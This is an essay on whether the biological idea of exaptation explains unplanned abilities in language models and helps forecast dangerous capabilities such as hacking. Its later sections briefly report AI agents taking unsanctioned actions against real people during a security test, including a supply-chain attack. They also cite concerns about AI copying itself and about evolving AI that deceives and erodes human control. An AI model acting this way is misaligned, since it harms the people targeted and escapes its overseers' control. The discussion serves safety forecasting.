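# How well the exaptation analogy holds for AI capabilities and safety forecasting

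## What exaptation means in biology and what is claimed for AI

In evolutionary biology, an exaptation is a trait that is useful now but evolved for a different use, or for none. The standard example is the feather. Live Science's *Exaptation* notes that the earliest feathers belonged to dinosaurs that could not fly. On a common account, feathers first kept those animals warm, and some of their descendants later began to use them for flight. Biologists call this shift of an existing trait to a new use co-option. When it happened, the feather was an adaptation for warmth (a trait that evolved for the use it has) and an exaptation for flight. Birds whose feathers were slightly better shaped for flying then left more offspring, and the improvements that accumulated are secondary adaptations, which are refinements of a co-opted trait for its new use.

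Writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed the term "exaptation" to describe the many abilities of language models that developers never set out to train. Some of them base forecasts on the comparison. Whether it supports those forecasts depends first on what the term requires in biology, which is more than its popular use suggests.

### Origin and use

The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the term "exaptation" because biologists were using "adaptation" in two ways. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, explained that George Williams had kept "adaptation" for features that selection built for their present role, while Walter Bock applied it to any feature that now helps an organism survive and reproduce, whatever its history. The two usages classify a case that Darwin had noticed differently. The skull bones of a newborn mammal have not yet fused, and the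 gaps between them help the head through the birth canal. But young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of an egg, have the same gaps. Darwin inferred that the gaps came from the laws of growth and that mammals took advantage of them later. The gaps are an adaptation for birth in Bock's usage but not in Williams's, and Williams had no noun for such features.

Gould and Vrba supplied the noun by sorting traits on two questions at once, how the trait arose and what it does now.

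| How the trait arose | Present use | Name of the trait | Name of what it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection built it for its present use | Yes | Adaptation | Function |
| Selection built it for a different use | Yes, after co-option | Exaptation | Effect |
| Selection did not build it for any use | Yes, after co-option | Exaptation | Effect |
| Any origin | None | Nonaptation | – |

An "effect" in this vocabulary can be important. The gaps in the skull may be indispensable to mammalian birth, but easing birth is still an effect and not their function, because they did not evolve through selection for easier birth.

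The labels also apply to a trait only in relation to a particular use. Gould and Vrba give the example of the black heron of Africa, which spreads its wings over shallow water and spots small fish in the shade. The wing is an adaptation for flight and an exaptation for shading, while the inherited wing-spreading posture is an adaptation for fishing. Gould and Vrba also describe the history of birds as a chain of such steps, in which feathers selected for warmth became useful for catching insects, and large arm feathers selected for catching insects became useful for flight. They used this chain, a common hypothesis, to illustrate their terms and did not vouch for it.

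Some biologists think the word "exaptation" was a mistake. Why Evolution Is True's *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015) uses the example of penguins, whose flying wings were reshaped by selection for swimming. The earliest known fossil penguins already swam and did not fly, but their wings were less modified than those of later species. On this view, a change of use is an ordinary part of adaptation and needs no separate name. Figueredo and Berry (2002), in *Just not so stories*, go further and argue that any effect that contributes to survival and reproduction is an adaptive function, since selection acts regardless of what the original function might have been.

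Gould and Vrba partly conceded this objection in advance. They expected most complex features to be mixtures of a co-opted core and later refinements, and argued that the two can in principle be told apart. That seems right for feathers, whose basic design evolved before flight and was modified afterward. The objection still limits the term, because "exaptation" describes a trait best at the moment of co-option and less well the longer selection has worked on the new use.

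### Spandrels

Before the word "exaptation" was coined, biology already had a name, "spandrel", for a trait that selection didn't build for anything and that exists only because it comes with the structure of something else. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) illustrates the idea with St Mark's in Venice, where a dome resting on rounded arches leaves tapering triangular spaces where the arches meet. The mosaicists filled each of the four spaces with an evangelist above and a man pouring water from a pitcher below. The design fits so well that a visitor might think the spaces were made for it, though they would have been there anyway. In a later interview, *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould traced the idea of exaptation to this argument and wished he had thought of the word in time to use it there.

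The word "spandrel" refers to a feature's origin, not its use. A triangle of masonry is a spandrel whether or not it is decorated, and a biological spandrel becomes an exaptation only once an organism uses it. Gould used snails as an example in his 1997 paper *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*. A shell that coils around an axis leaves a hollow, the umbilicus, along that axis. Most snails don't use it, but a few species brood their eggs there, which makes it an exaptation in those species.

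San Marco turned out to be an awkward example. The triangles are properly called pendentives, and Steadman's *The spandrels of San Marco or rather the pendentives* recounts how the engineering historian Robert Mark pointed out that they carry the load of the dome down to the columns. Gould answered that "spandrel" could cover "spaces left over" in general, pendentives included. His answer defends the term, but the episode still shows how the method can go wrong, since two eminent biologists mistook a part for a mere byproduct because they did not know what it did.

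A byproduct can also be large and useful. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* describes a mathematical model of human evolution in which selection acts directly on the number of mature ovarian follicles, and the brain expands as a byproduct, or spandrel. In the model, larger brains also raise fitness for much of the period.

### What a claim of exaptation needs

Anyone who calls something an exaptation has to supply four things.

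1. A trait, meaning a part or behaviour with a history of its own. Gould and Lewontin's caution here is the human chin, which is the product of two growth fields in the jaw. Biologists who treated it as a single thing arrived at the wrong account of its origin.
2. A history of selection. The claimant has to say what selection favoured in the ancestors, and show that it built the trait for some other use or built something else that brought the trait along.
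3. A change of use. The trait must come to do something that had no part in explaining why it arose.
4. A benefit to the bearer. The new use has to help the organism that carries the trait to survive or reproduce. People stuff pillows with goose feathers, but that does not make the feathers an exaptation of the goose.

The history is the hardest to supply. Gould and Lewontin's main complaint about their colleagues was that "plausible stories can always be told", and they gave David Barash's bluebird experiment as an example. Barash placed a stuffed male near two nests, once before the eggs were laid and twice after, at ten-day intervals. The returning males attacked the model, and their own mates, less each time. Barash concluded that males guard against infidelity when another male could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males had learned that the model was a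 fake, which Barash could have checked by showing it for the first time after laying. Another team repeated the work on a related species, found no such aggression towards mates, and explained the difference with a new adaptive story.

Stories of co-option are just as easy to invent. Some colleagues told Gould and Vrba that they preferred Bock's broad definition because an experiment can show what a trait does today, while its origin often can't be determined. Gould and Vrba replied that the question of origin was hard but not hopeless, and that finding a small, feathered running dinosaur ancestral to birds would settle it for feathers. Paleontologists have since found feathered dinosaurs that could not fly, which meets the substance of that test. These fossils show that feathers came before flight, but the claim that feathers were first for warmth is still an inference.

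Biologists accept fossils showing that a trait existed before its current use as evidence of exaptation. They also accept comparisons between related species, which Darwin used in his argument about the skull. Gould and Vrba applied this method to the spotted hyena, whose females have genitals that look almost exactly like the male's and display them in a greeting ceremony. The leading expert on the species had concluded that the organs evolved for the greeting. Gould and Vrba proposed that they were a byproduct of high levels of male hormones, which also make the females large and dominant. Measurements published in 1979 showed as much of these hormones in female spotted hyenas as in males, and much less in the females of two related species that have neither the dominance nor the unusual organs. This pattern fits the byproduct account, though Gould and Vrba admitted that the causation could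 be reversed.

The best evidence for exaptation is a record of the change. In Richard Lenski's experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, one of twelve populations began to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen after about 31,000 generations. Genetic analysis traced the ability to a gene duplication that switched on a transport protein the cells normally make only when oxygen is absent. Researchers therefore know the protein's old use, its new use and the mutation that connects them. A good fit between a trait and its present job is weak evidence of how the trait originated, because secondary adaptation can refine a co-opted trait until it looks as if it evolved for that job.

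*The Elephant and the Spandrel* describes the merits of the 1979 paper on spandrels as still contested. The concepts of exaptation and spandrels have been better received than the paper's polemic. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* counts both as textbook biology that has produced testable hypotheses.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large collection of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, developers split enormous quantities of mostly human-written text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network predicts each token from those before it. Gradient descent then calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error and adjusts the weights accordingly, and the process repeats many times. Post-training continues to adjust the weights,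 but with different targets. Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, describes its two classic forms, which are training on written instructions paired with good answers and reinforcement learning, in which a second network trained to predict human preferences scores the model's outputs. Developers now also reward models for completing tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests. Engineers often call this later training "adaptation", as does *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026), but they mean any modification of a trained model, regardless of what a biologist would say its traits were selected for.

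### Three things called exaptation in AI

Much of the writing about exaptation and AI is about the new uses people find for a product. Innovation researchers have used "exaptation" in this way for years. *Accelerated innovation through repurposing* gives the examples of the audio compact disc, which became a storage medium for computer data, and the barcode scanner's laser, which was later used in surgical tools. *The Emergence of Novel Product Uses* studied how customers altered IKEA furniture and separated adaptive changes, such as decorating a table, from exaptive ones, such as turning a curtain rod into a paper dispenser. *Exaptation in AI Development*, on the popular website You On AI Field Guide, extends the pattern to language models and concludes that the most consequential uses of AI in 2035 are probably ones that nobody in 2025 had imagined. That may be true, but in these cases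 the users find the new use and benefit from it, and the model itself need not change. In biological exaptation, the organism that has the trait benefits from its new use, as a bird does when its feathers help it fly.

The term is also applied to research ideas, which persist or die out in a research community and can later find a new use. *There are futures that benchmark-driven AI cannot see*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that breakthroughs often come from ideas that once looked uncompetitive, and that such ideas have nowhere to survive in a field that ranks everything by benchmark scores. It proposes remedies such as long-term funding and venues for work that cannot be compared on a leaderboard.

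The subject here is abilities inside a model, which forecasters of dangerous capabilities have to predict. Nate Soares's "sharp left turn" is also about these abilities. He argues that an AI's capabilities may at some point generalise far beyond its training while its alignment does not.

Gould and Vrba anticipated the comparison in their remarks on the human brain. They argued that selection built the brain for some set of tasks, but that such a complex structure can also do countless things selection never favoured, and that most of what it now does is exaptation. You On AI Field Guide's *Spandrels of AI Systems* applies this idea directly to AI, claiming that reasoning, creativity and hallucination are byproducts of the complexity that text prediction requires, but it offers no test of the claim. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) makes a more careful comparison, between a next-word predictor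 asked to translate and a mammalian body plan that evolved for four legs and now walks on two. In Nolfi's account, by contrast, a model can better predict what a character in a story will say next if it can infer what the character wants and knows, so training on prediction indirectly produces those skills. If so, the skills were useful to the training task all along, and it is not obvious that their use has changed.

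*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) makes the most specific claim and supports it with an experiment. It studied 192 attention heads in Gemma 4 31B, an openly available Google model, using weights trained only on text. Attention heads are the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on at each point. Bektursun first scored how strongly each head attends to matching words in 95 English sentences. He then froze the weights, attached a small trainable interface and trained the combination on four tasks without language, including copying bit strings and adding binary numbers. Switching off each head in turn showed how much the errors grew without it. A head counted as "exapted" if it ranked in the top 38 for matching words and was also the first or second most important head for one of the tasks. Five heads ranked first or second on some task, and four of them were in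 the top 38. Under the paper's most conservative statistical test, such an overlap would occur by chance with a probability of about 1.3 per cent.

One of the four heads also mattered in a simulated robot task. With a single frozen layer of the model in the control system, the robot succeeded 60 per cent of the time on average, although one of the three training runs failed completely. With random weights in the same layer, it succeeded about 1 per cent of the time. In one trained system, switching off that head cut success from 63 to 10 per cent, while switching off a comparison head in the same layer cut it only to 47. The difference was smaller on average when Bektursun repeated the test over five runs. The four heads on their own were not enough for any of the tasks, and two other control tasks relied on a layer that contains none of them.

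The experiment does well on two of the four requirements, the trait and the change of use, because it identifies particular components and finds them at work on inputs that were absent from pretraining. Its evidence about the trait's history is weaker. Bektursun measured the finished model, so the evidence that these heads arose for matching words is that they do it now and that the training data was text. This is close to the inference from present use to origin that Gould and Vrba warned against. Nothing in the experiment corresponds to a benefit to the bearer, since the researcher built the interface and chose the tasks, and the frozen weights stayed the same whether or not the robot succeeded.

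## Selection, lineages and the classification of unplanned AI capabilities

Bektursun's experiment left two requirements open: a history of selection and a benefit to the bearer. Whether any AI capability can meet them depends on how closely training resembles natural selection.

### Whether training counts as selection

Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* reviews the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals in a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must inherit them. A single training run seems to fail all three. It has one network, with no rivals or offspring, and nothing in it dies. Gradient descent also calculates each change to the weights from the model's error, whereas a mutation occurs whether or not it will help.

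The mathematics of selection and of learning from reward nevertheless overlap. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, describe a simple learner that picks responses at random and, after each success, increases the weight on the response it picked in proportion to the payoff. Eventually it picks one of the best responses almost every time. The same description fits natural selection if the weights are treated as shares of a population and the payoffs as fitness.

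An invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that 10 per cent of a population has trait A and leaves two offspring each, while 90 per cent has trait B and leaves one. In the next generation, the share with trait A is

(0.10 × 2) / (0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.20 / 1.10 ≈ 0.18

Over three more generations, the trait's share rises to 0.31, 0.47 and 0.64. Each new share is the old share multiplied by the trait's payoff and divided by the average payoff. The same calculation applies to a learner that gives response A with a probability of 0.10 and multiplies the weight on each response by its payoff.

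The formula leaves out much of what happens in AI training. It only redistributes shares among existing responses, so a response whose share starts at zero stays there. It also treats responses as separate, but in a neural network they depend on the same weights, so an adjustment that improves one answer can change the model's behaviour on inputs that never appeared in training. Byproducts can arise this way. Finally, the formula describes learning from reward, which belongs to post-training. In pretraining, the network learns by predicting the next token, and the correct answer is already in the text, so no reward is needed.

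Anyone who wants to call pretraining selection therefore has to find a population in it. The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, propose the set of all possible weight settings, with each step of gradient descent as a small mutation. But a training run has only one setting at a time, and settings that never exist cannot compete with it. Their definition of evolution also requires blind variation, which gradient descent does not provide. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) concedes that the variation is biased but still counts gradient descent as cumulative selection, because including biased search "seems to do little harm". *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) looks for the variation inside the network. The random starting weights contain many patterns, and gradient descent strengthens those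 that reduce error and weakens the rest. This is the most promising proposal, because the patterns exist at the same time and it makes sense to ask why some lasted.

The lack of a population matters more than the bias for a claim of exaptation. The claim requires a process in which a trait's effects explain why the trait is there. Gradient descent connects a trait's effects to its presence more directly than natural selection does, because it changes each weight according to how the change would affect the error.

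### Function without reproduction

In the philosophy of biology, the traditional "selected effects" theory holds that a trait's function is whatever selection favoured it for. If zebras have stripes because stripes deterred biting flies, the function of the stripes is to deter flies. Most versions of the theory apply only to things that reproduce, but Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, drops that restriction. Connections between neurons do not reproduce, but some outlast others because of what they do, and Garson argues that this is enough to give them a function. He also applies the theory to trial-and-error learning, so if an animal pulls a lever more often because doing so has brought it food, the function of pulling the lever is to get food.

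Critics replied that the theory implies that rocks have functions. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, yet nobody thinks that hardness has the function of resisting erosion. Garson answered that selection needs a population whose members affect one another's chances, and the critics then offered the counterexample of rocks grinding against each other in a tumbler. Garson's 2024 version of the theory requires members to affect one another through their use of common resources, which excludes the rocks in the tumbler because they use nothing in common.

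Patterns in a neural network arguably pass this test, because the error left to reduce is a limited resource that they share. Once one pattern predicts closing brackets well, little error remains for a rival pattern to reduce, so gradient descent does little to strengthen the rival. This stretches Garson's theory, which he intended for biological functions, not those of artefacts. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) takes a similar step by identifying the function of a weight configuration with its role in reducing error during training. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) accepts that models undergo something like learning but finds it less clear that they undergo the relevant kind of selection.

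The philosopher Brandon Conley keeps the requirement of reproduction, and on his view a neural connection would derive its function from the brain mechanism that produces it. By the same reasoning, a component of a language model would derive its function from the training procedure. Because people built that procedure for a purpose, it would be harder to say that a model had functions nobody planned. This difficulty does not arise on Garson's theory. A component is an adaptation for an effect if training kept it because of that effect, whatever the developers intended.

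### AI lineages

Models don't reproduce during a training run, but developers can copy a finished model's weights and train the copies further. Each descendant inherits every weight and then diverges. Thousands of publicly available models descend in this way from a few ancestors. Distillation is closer to teaching than to genetic inheritance, because developers train a new model on the outputs of an older one, which passes on behaviour but not weights.

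Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights made at intervals during training. EleutherAI, a research group, published 154 for each model in its Pythia family. A researcher can test every checkpoint for an ability, or restart training from one with different data and see whether the ability still appears. Lenski's frozen samples of *E. coli* permit similar replays, which a fossil record does not allow. Checkpoints could strengthen a claim like Bektursun's by showing what the heads did when they first formed. The companies that train the most capable models rarely publish their checkpoints.

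Boudry and Friederich point out that developers borrow improvements from unrelated models and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, which makes AI lineages more tangled than a family tree. They argue that the more tangled lineages become, the less natural selection explains about them. Bacteria also exchange genes across lineages, however, so tangling alone does not rule out selection. Boudry and Friederich put more weight on the foresight of engineers, who can partly predict what a change will do.

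Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026) that this human direction may not last. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They warn that selfish replication in such settings reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple digital systems. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper, they add that evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations.

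The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a version on his own site, discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it and tests the result. Müller and his co-authors see such methods as moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry answers that the process is breeding, because the tests are coding benchmarks chosen by people.

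The two sides also disagree about open models, which many users, hobbyists and competitors copy and modify. Müller et al. compare this process to ecology, while Boudry compares it to the history of dogs, which thousands of breeders shaped without any central plan. Boudry's comparison fits current models better, since people still decide which ones to copy, but it is less reassuring about control. Müller et al. object that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk yield, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which could close the intelligence gap that lets humans stay in charge. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control, but a chess program can act only on a chessboard.

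In their July *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) added that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. They acknowledged that this ability did not come from evolution, but said it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) accepted the distinction between the scenarios but asked for measurable thresholds, because without them regulators could not tell when a system had become evolvable enough to need controls.

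Selection can act on AI at two levels. During training, gradient descent keeps patterns that reduce error. People also copy some models and abandon others. The same ability can be a byproduct at one level and a reason for success at the other, so anyone who calls an ability an exaptation has to specify the level.

### Unplanned and unrewarded abilities

Many descriptions of AI abilities as exaptations conflate developers not intending an ability with training not rewarding it. Gradient descent responds to error, regardless of what developers intended. If an ability helps a model predict its training text, training can build it for that use, and the ability is then an adaptation even though nobody planned it.

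The distinction matters for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and that is unusually good at breaking into software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether it could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the flaws, and Mozilla had since repaired them. Opus 4.6 had produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, but Mythos Preview produced 181 when the experiment was repeated. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" this ability, and they attribute it to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

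By that account, the hacking is a byproduct capability, something a model can do that its developers did not set out to train. Whether it is also an exaptation depends on what the training rewarded.

| What training rewarded | Label for the hacking ability |
|---|---|
| Predicting text about attacks, or completing security tasks | Unplanned adaptation |
| Writing and repairing ordinary software, using skills that also serve for attacks | Exaptation |
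| Other tasks, with hacking as an accompaniment that helped with none of them | Spandrel, which becomes an exaptation once the ability is useful |

Anthropic's statement does not show which of these rows applies. Models learn from large collections of public text and code, including writing about security, and a developer can reward coding tasks that involve security without intending to train a model to hack.

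"Hacking" may also be too broad to count as one trait, like the chin in Gould and Lewontin's example. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Finding a flaw is part of repairing it, so training that rewards repairs also rewards finding flaws. Exploiting a flaw is less closely connected to ordinary programming, so the case for exaptation is stronger there.

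### Three tests

One way to tell an adaptation from a spandrel is to try to remove the trait. No architect could remove the triangles at San Marco while keeping the dome and its arches. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tried to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, by filtering it from the text on which they trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted later attempts to teach them this knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text.

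This result supports calling the capability an unplanned adaptation. The knowledge depended on particular documents that training had rewarded the model for predicting, and it did not come automatically with general ability. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. That skill is general, and its use on biological threats looks more like exaptation. The method is also limited as a test, because an ability that combines general reasoning with a few specialised facts will disappear without those facts. Carlini and colleagues report that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. This suggests that its hacking ability would be hard to remove without also harming its ability to repair flaws, which favours exaptation or a spandrel, although the evidence does not come from a removal experiment.

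Another test is to look for traces of an earlier use. The move from four legs to two left humans prone to back pain, and *Embers of Autoregression* looked for similar weaknesses in language models. In one task, GPT-4 had to decode a simple cipher by shifting each letter a fixed number of places. The procedure is the same whatever the message, yet GPT-4 was right 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. GPT-4 also reversed lists of words with 97 per cent accuracy when the answer was a likely sentence and 53 per cent when it was not.

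Those results are from 2023. A year later McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model (one trained to work through intermediate steps before answering), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* The model did much better than the earlier ones, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it still did better when the answer was likely text than when it was unlikely.

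A bias towards likely words helps a model predict text but makes unlikely messages harder to decipher, so these traces support exaptation. They do not prove it, since a human code-breaker also finds a sensible sentence easier to recover than a random one. Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws, so it was not simply recalling them. To look for traces of text prediction, researchers would have to compare its success on equally difficult software of familiar and unfamiliar kinds.

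The remaining test is whether later training refined the ability for its new use. Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate the difference with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but once children played with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the manufacturer seems to have left the basic product largely unchanged, so Grzankowski and colleagues deny that it is a lubricant. In biological terms, WD-40's use as a lubricant resembles a plain exaptation, while Play-Doh has undergone secondary adaptation. Grzankowski and colleagues group language models with Play-Doh because post-training optimises them to answer questions and give advice.

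In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with base models, which have had only pretraining. Without changing the base models' weights, they activated reasoning mechanisms already inside them at selected moments. On mathematics problems, this closed up to 91 per cent of the performance gap to the reasoning models while intervening on only 12 per cent of the tokens. Post-training in these cases seems mostly to have taught the models when to use reasoning mechanisms they already had.

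That supports co-option followed by light secondary adaptation, if the mechanisms originally served some other use. They may not have, because pretraining text contains many worked solutions, and a mechanism that helped predict them was already doing something close to reasoning. For Mythos Preview, the test depends on whether post-training rewarded successful attacks. If it did, the ability is now at least partly an adaptation, even if it began as a side effect of programming skill.

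### Who benefits

During training, a model has a rough equivalent of the benefit that biology requires, because patterns that reduce error or earn reward are more likely to last. This selection ends once developers deploy the model with fixed weights. Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that a moth's deceptive markings affect how many copies of its genes survive, but that deceiving people has no effect on whether a deployed model is propagated. He overstates the point, because people do copy models that perform well and train successors on their outputs, though this depends on human decisions.

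A new use for a fixed model therefore benefits the user directly, but it benefits the model's lineage only if it leads people to copy the model or build on it. Mythos Preview's hacking ability initially limited its spread. Anthropic released the model only to some industry partners and open-source developers, so that they could begin securing important software before models with similar abilities became widely available.

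## What the analogy implies for forecasting dangerous capabilities

If dangerous abilities arise in AI models the way exaptations arise in organisms, forecasting them may be impossible in principle. Some theoretical biologists argue that nobody can know in advance what new uses a trait will have. But other biologists have counted potential exaptations and found regular patterns.

### Listing uses in advance

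Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that nobody could write down a phase space for evolution in advance. A phase space is the set of all states a system could be in. A physicist predicting a planet's path knows in advance which quantities matter, such as position and momentum, and every possible state is a combination of their values. In evolution, a part of an organism has many effects, and which of them matter depends on the rest of the organism and on its surroundings, which also change. Selection reveals a new use only after organisms have survived by it. The possible uses of a part are therefore "indefinite and unorderable", so no procedure can list them and no law can predict which will come next.

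One example from Longo and colleagues is the swim bladder, the sac of gas that keeps many fish from sinking or floating upwards. They say it evolved from the lungs of lungfish, after water got into some of those lungs and left a sac containing both air and water. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live inside them, which had not been possible before. Longo and colleagues argue that nobody could name every such change open to humans over the next three million years, because nobody could list all the environments in which selection might act, or know that the list was complete.

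That answer is hard to dispute, but an incomplete list of capabilities can still include the one we need to forecast. People named hacking and weapons work as dangers long before models were good at either. OpenAI has defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Forecasting when a model will meet that definition doesn't require a list of everything else the model might do.

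The argument is stronger within a named category. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test. AISI later examined why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or suppliers it relies on. The evaluators were already testing the model's hacking skill, but nobody had asked it to use the skill in that way.

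### Counting unselected abilities

We may be able to estimate how common exaptations are even if nobody can foresee a particular one. Hosseini and Wagner (2016), in *The potential for non-adaptive origins of evolutionary innovations in central carbon metabolism*, point out that individual examples such as feathers cannot show how common exaptations are, because that depends on what a whole system has the potential to do.

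Barve and Wagner (2013), in *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems*, used computer simulation to look for potential exaptations in metabolism. Biochemists know of more than 5,000 reactions that occur in living things, and any one organism uses only some of them. Barve and Wagner started with the reactions of *E. coli* and changed the set at random, step by step, requiring only that the network could still support life on one chosen food (strictly, a carbon source). They generated 500 such networks for each of 50 foods, or 25,000 in all. For each network, they calculated which of the other 49 foods could also support life, meaning that the network could make all the essential building blocks of a cell from that food alone. The procedure selected only for use of the chosen food, so any other food a network could use was a potential exaptation.

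Of the networks required to live on glucose, 96 per cent could also live on at least one other food, and the average was 4.86 others. The average was 9.75 for networks required to live on acetate and only 0.1 for those required to live on deoxyadenosine. Networks with more reactions had more potential exaptations.

It was harder to predict which extra foods a network could use, and these differed among glucose networks. A network was more likely to be able to use both of two foods if fewer reactions separated them, but the correlation between distance and the share of networks that could use both was noisy, at −0.42. Broad biochemical similarity was a better predictor.

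The simulation assumed that every network could bring each food into the cell, which real organisms often can't do, and it counted abilities that might become useful, not abilities that had already become useful. Outside researchers quoted by Quanta Magazine (2013) saw it as a first step towards measuring the contribution of exaptation, at least in metabolism. *Adaptive evolution of complex innovations through stepwise metabolic niche expansion* found that complex metabolic abilities can also evolve through adaptive steps alone as nutrients change. A large number of potential exaptations therefore does not show that most new abilities began as exaptations.

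These results are compatible with the argument of Longo and colleagues, because Barve and Wagner counted uses on a list they drew up themselves. Within such a list, unselected abilities can be common and statistically regular even when nobody can predict which network will have which ability. This is encouraging for forecasting dangerous capabilities, for which a partial list exists. But their numbers do not apply to AI. A comparable experiment would require training hundreds of models to the same standard on one task and counting the other tasks each could do. This is affordable only for small models, so forecasters of the most capable systems have to extrapolate from a short series of very different models.

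### The dispute over emergent abilities

A model's overall error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers add data and computing power. Nolfi is cautious about predicting which abilities a model of a given size will have, because the curve does not show which abilities come with a given reduction in error. He is more confident about what the full set of abilities could include. He argues that a model trained only to predict human writing needs only the abilities of the people who wrote it, so its full set of abilities is probably limited to theirs. It could still outperform any individual by combining what many people know.

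Nolfi's bound is little reassurance about hacking, because people can already do it. He also exempts systems that learn by trial and error, such as AlphaZero, which discovered Go strategies unknown to human players. Developers now reward language models for completing tasks, so the exemption also covers much of the models' post-training.

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that several abilities, including arithmetic, were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. They called these abilities emergent and concluded that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers, which can make a gradual improvement in skill look abrupt. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer that counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model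 that gets each digit right 80 per cent of the time will get the whole answer right about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 90 per cent per digit, it will get the whole answer right 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent per digit, 90 per cent of the time.

The same effect appears in tests of hacking. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The ability appeared suddenly if only complete attacks count, but the average number of steps completed rose less sharply, from 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6, to 22 for Mythos Preview.

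Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have increasingly measured quantities that can change gradually, such as steps completed or the length of task a model can handle. They can then investigate how much of a jump in capability remains when the scoring method isn't causing it.

### Mythos Preview against the trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives the best answer for hacking. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index. The method estimates each model's score together with each benchmark's difficulty, so models can be compared even if they did not all take the same tests. Some of the benchmarks give partial credit. ExploitBench, for instance, scores a model by how many of 16 increasingly powerful capabilities its attack on a browser component achieves. Epoch also corrected for impossible tasks. ExploitGym's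 developers estimated that only 60 to 70 per cent of its 898 flaws allow the required kind of attack, so Epoch treated 65 per cent as a perfect score on that benchmark.

Scores on the index had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview came out about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Anyone who extended the line would have expected a model as good as Mythos Preview in about November 2026, but it arrived in April. The jump appears even on a gradual measure, so scoring alone does not explain it.

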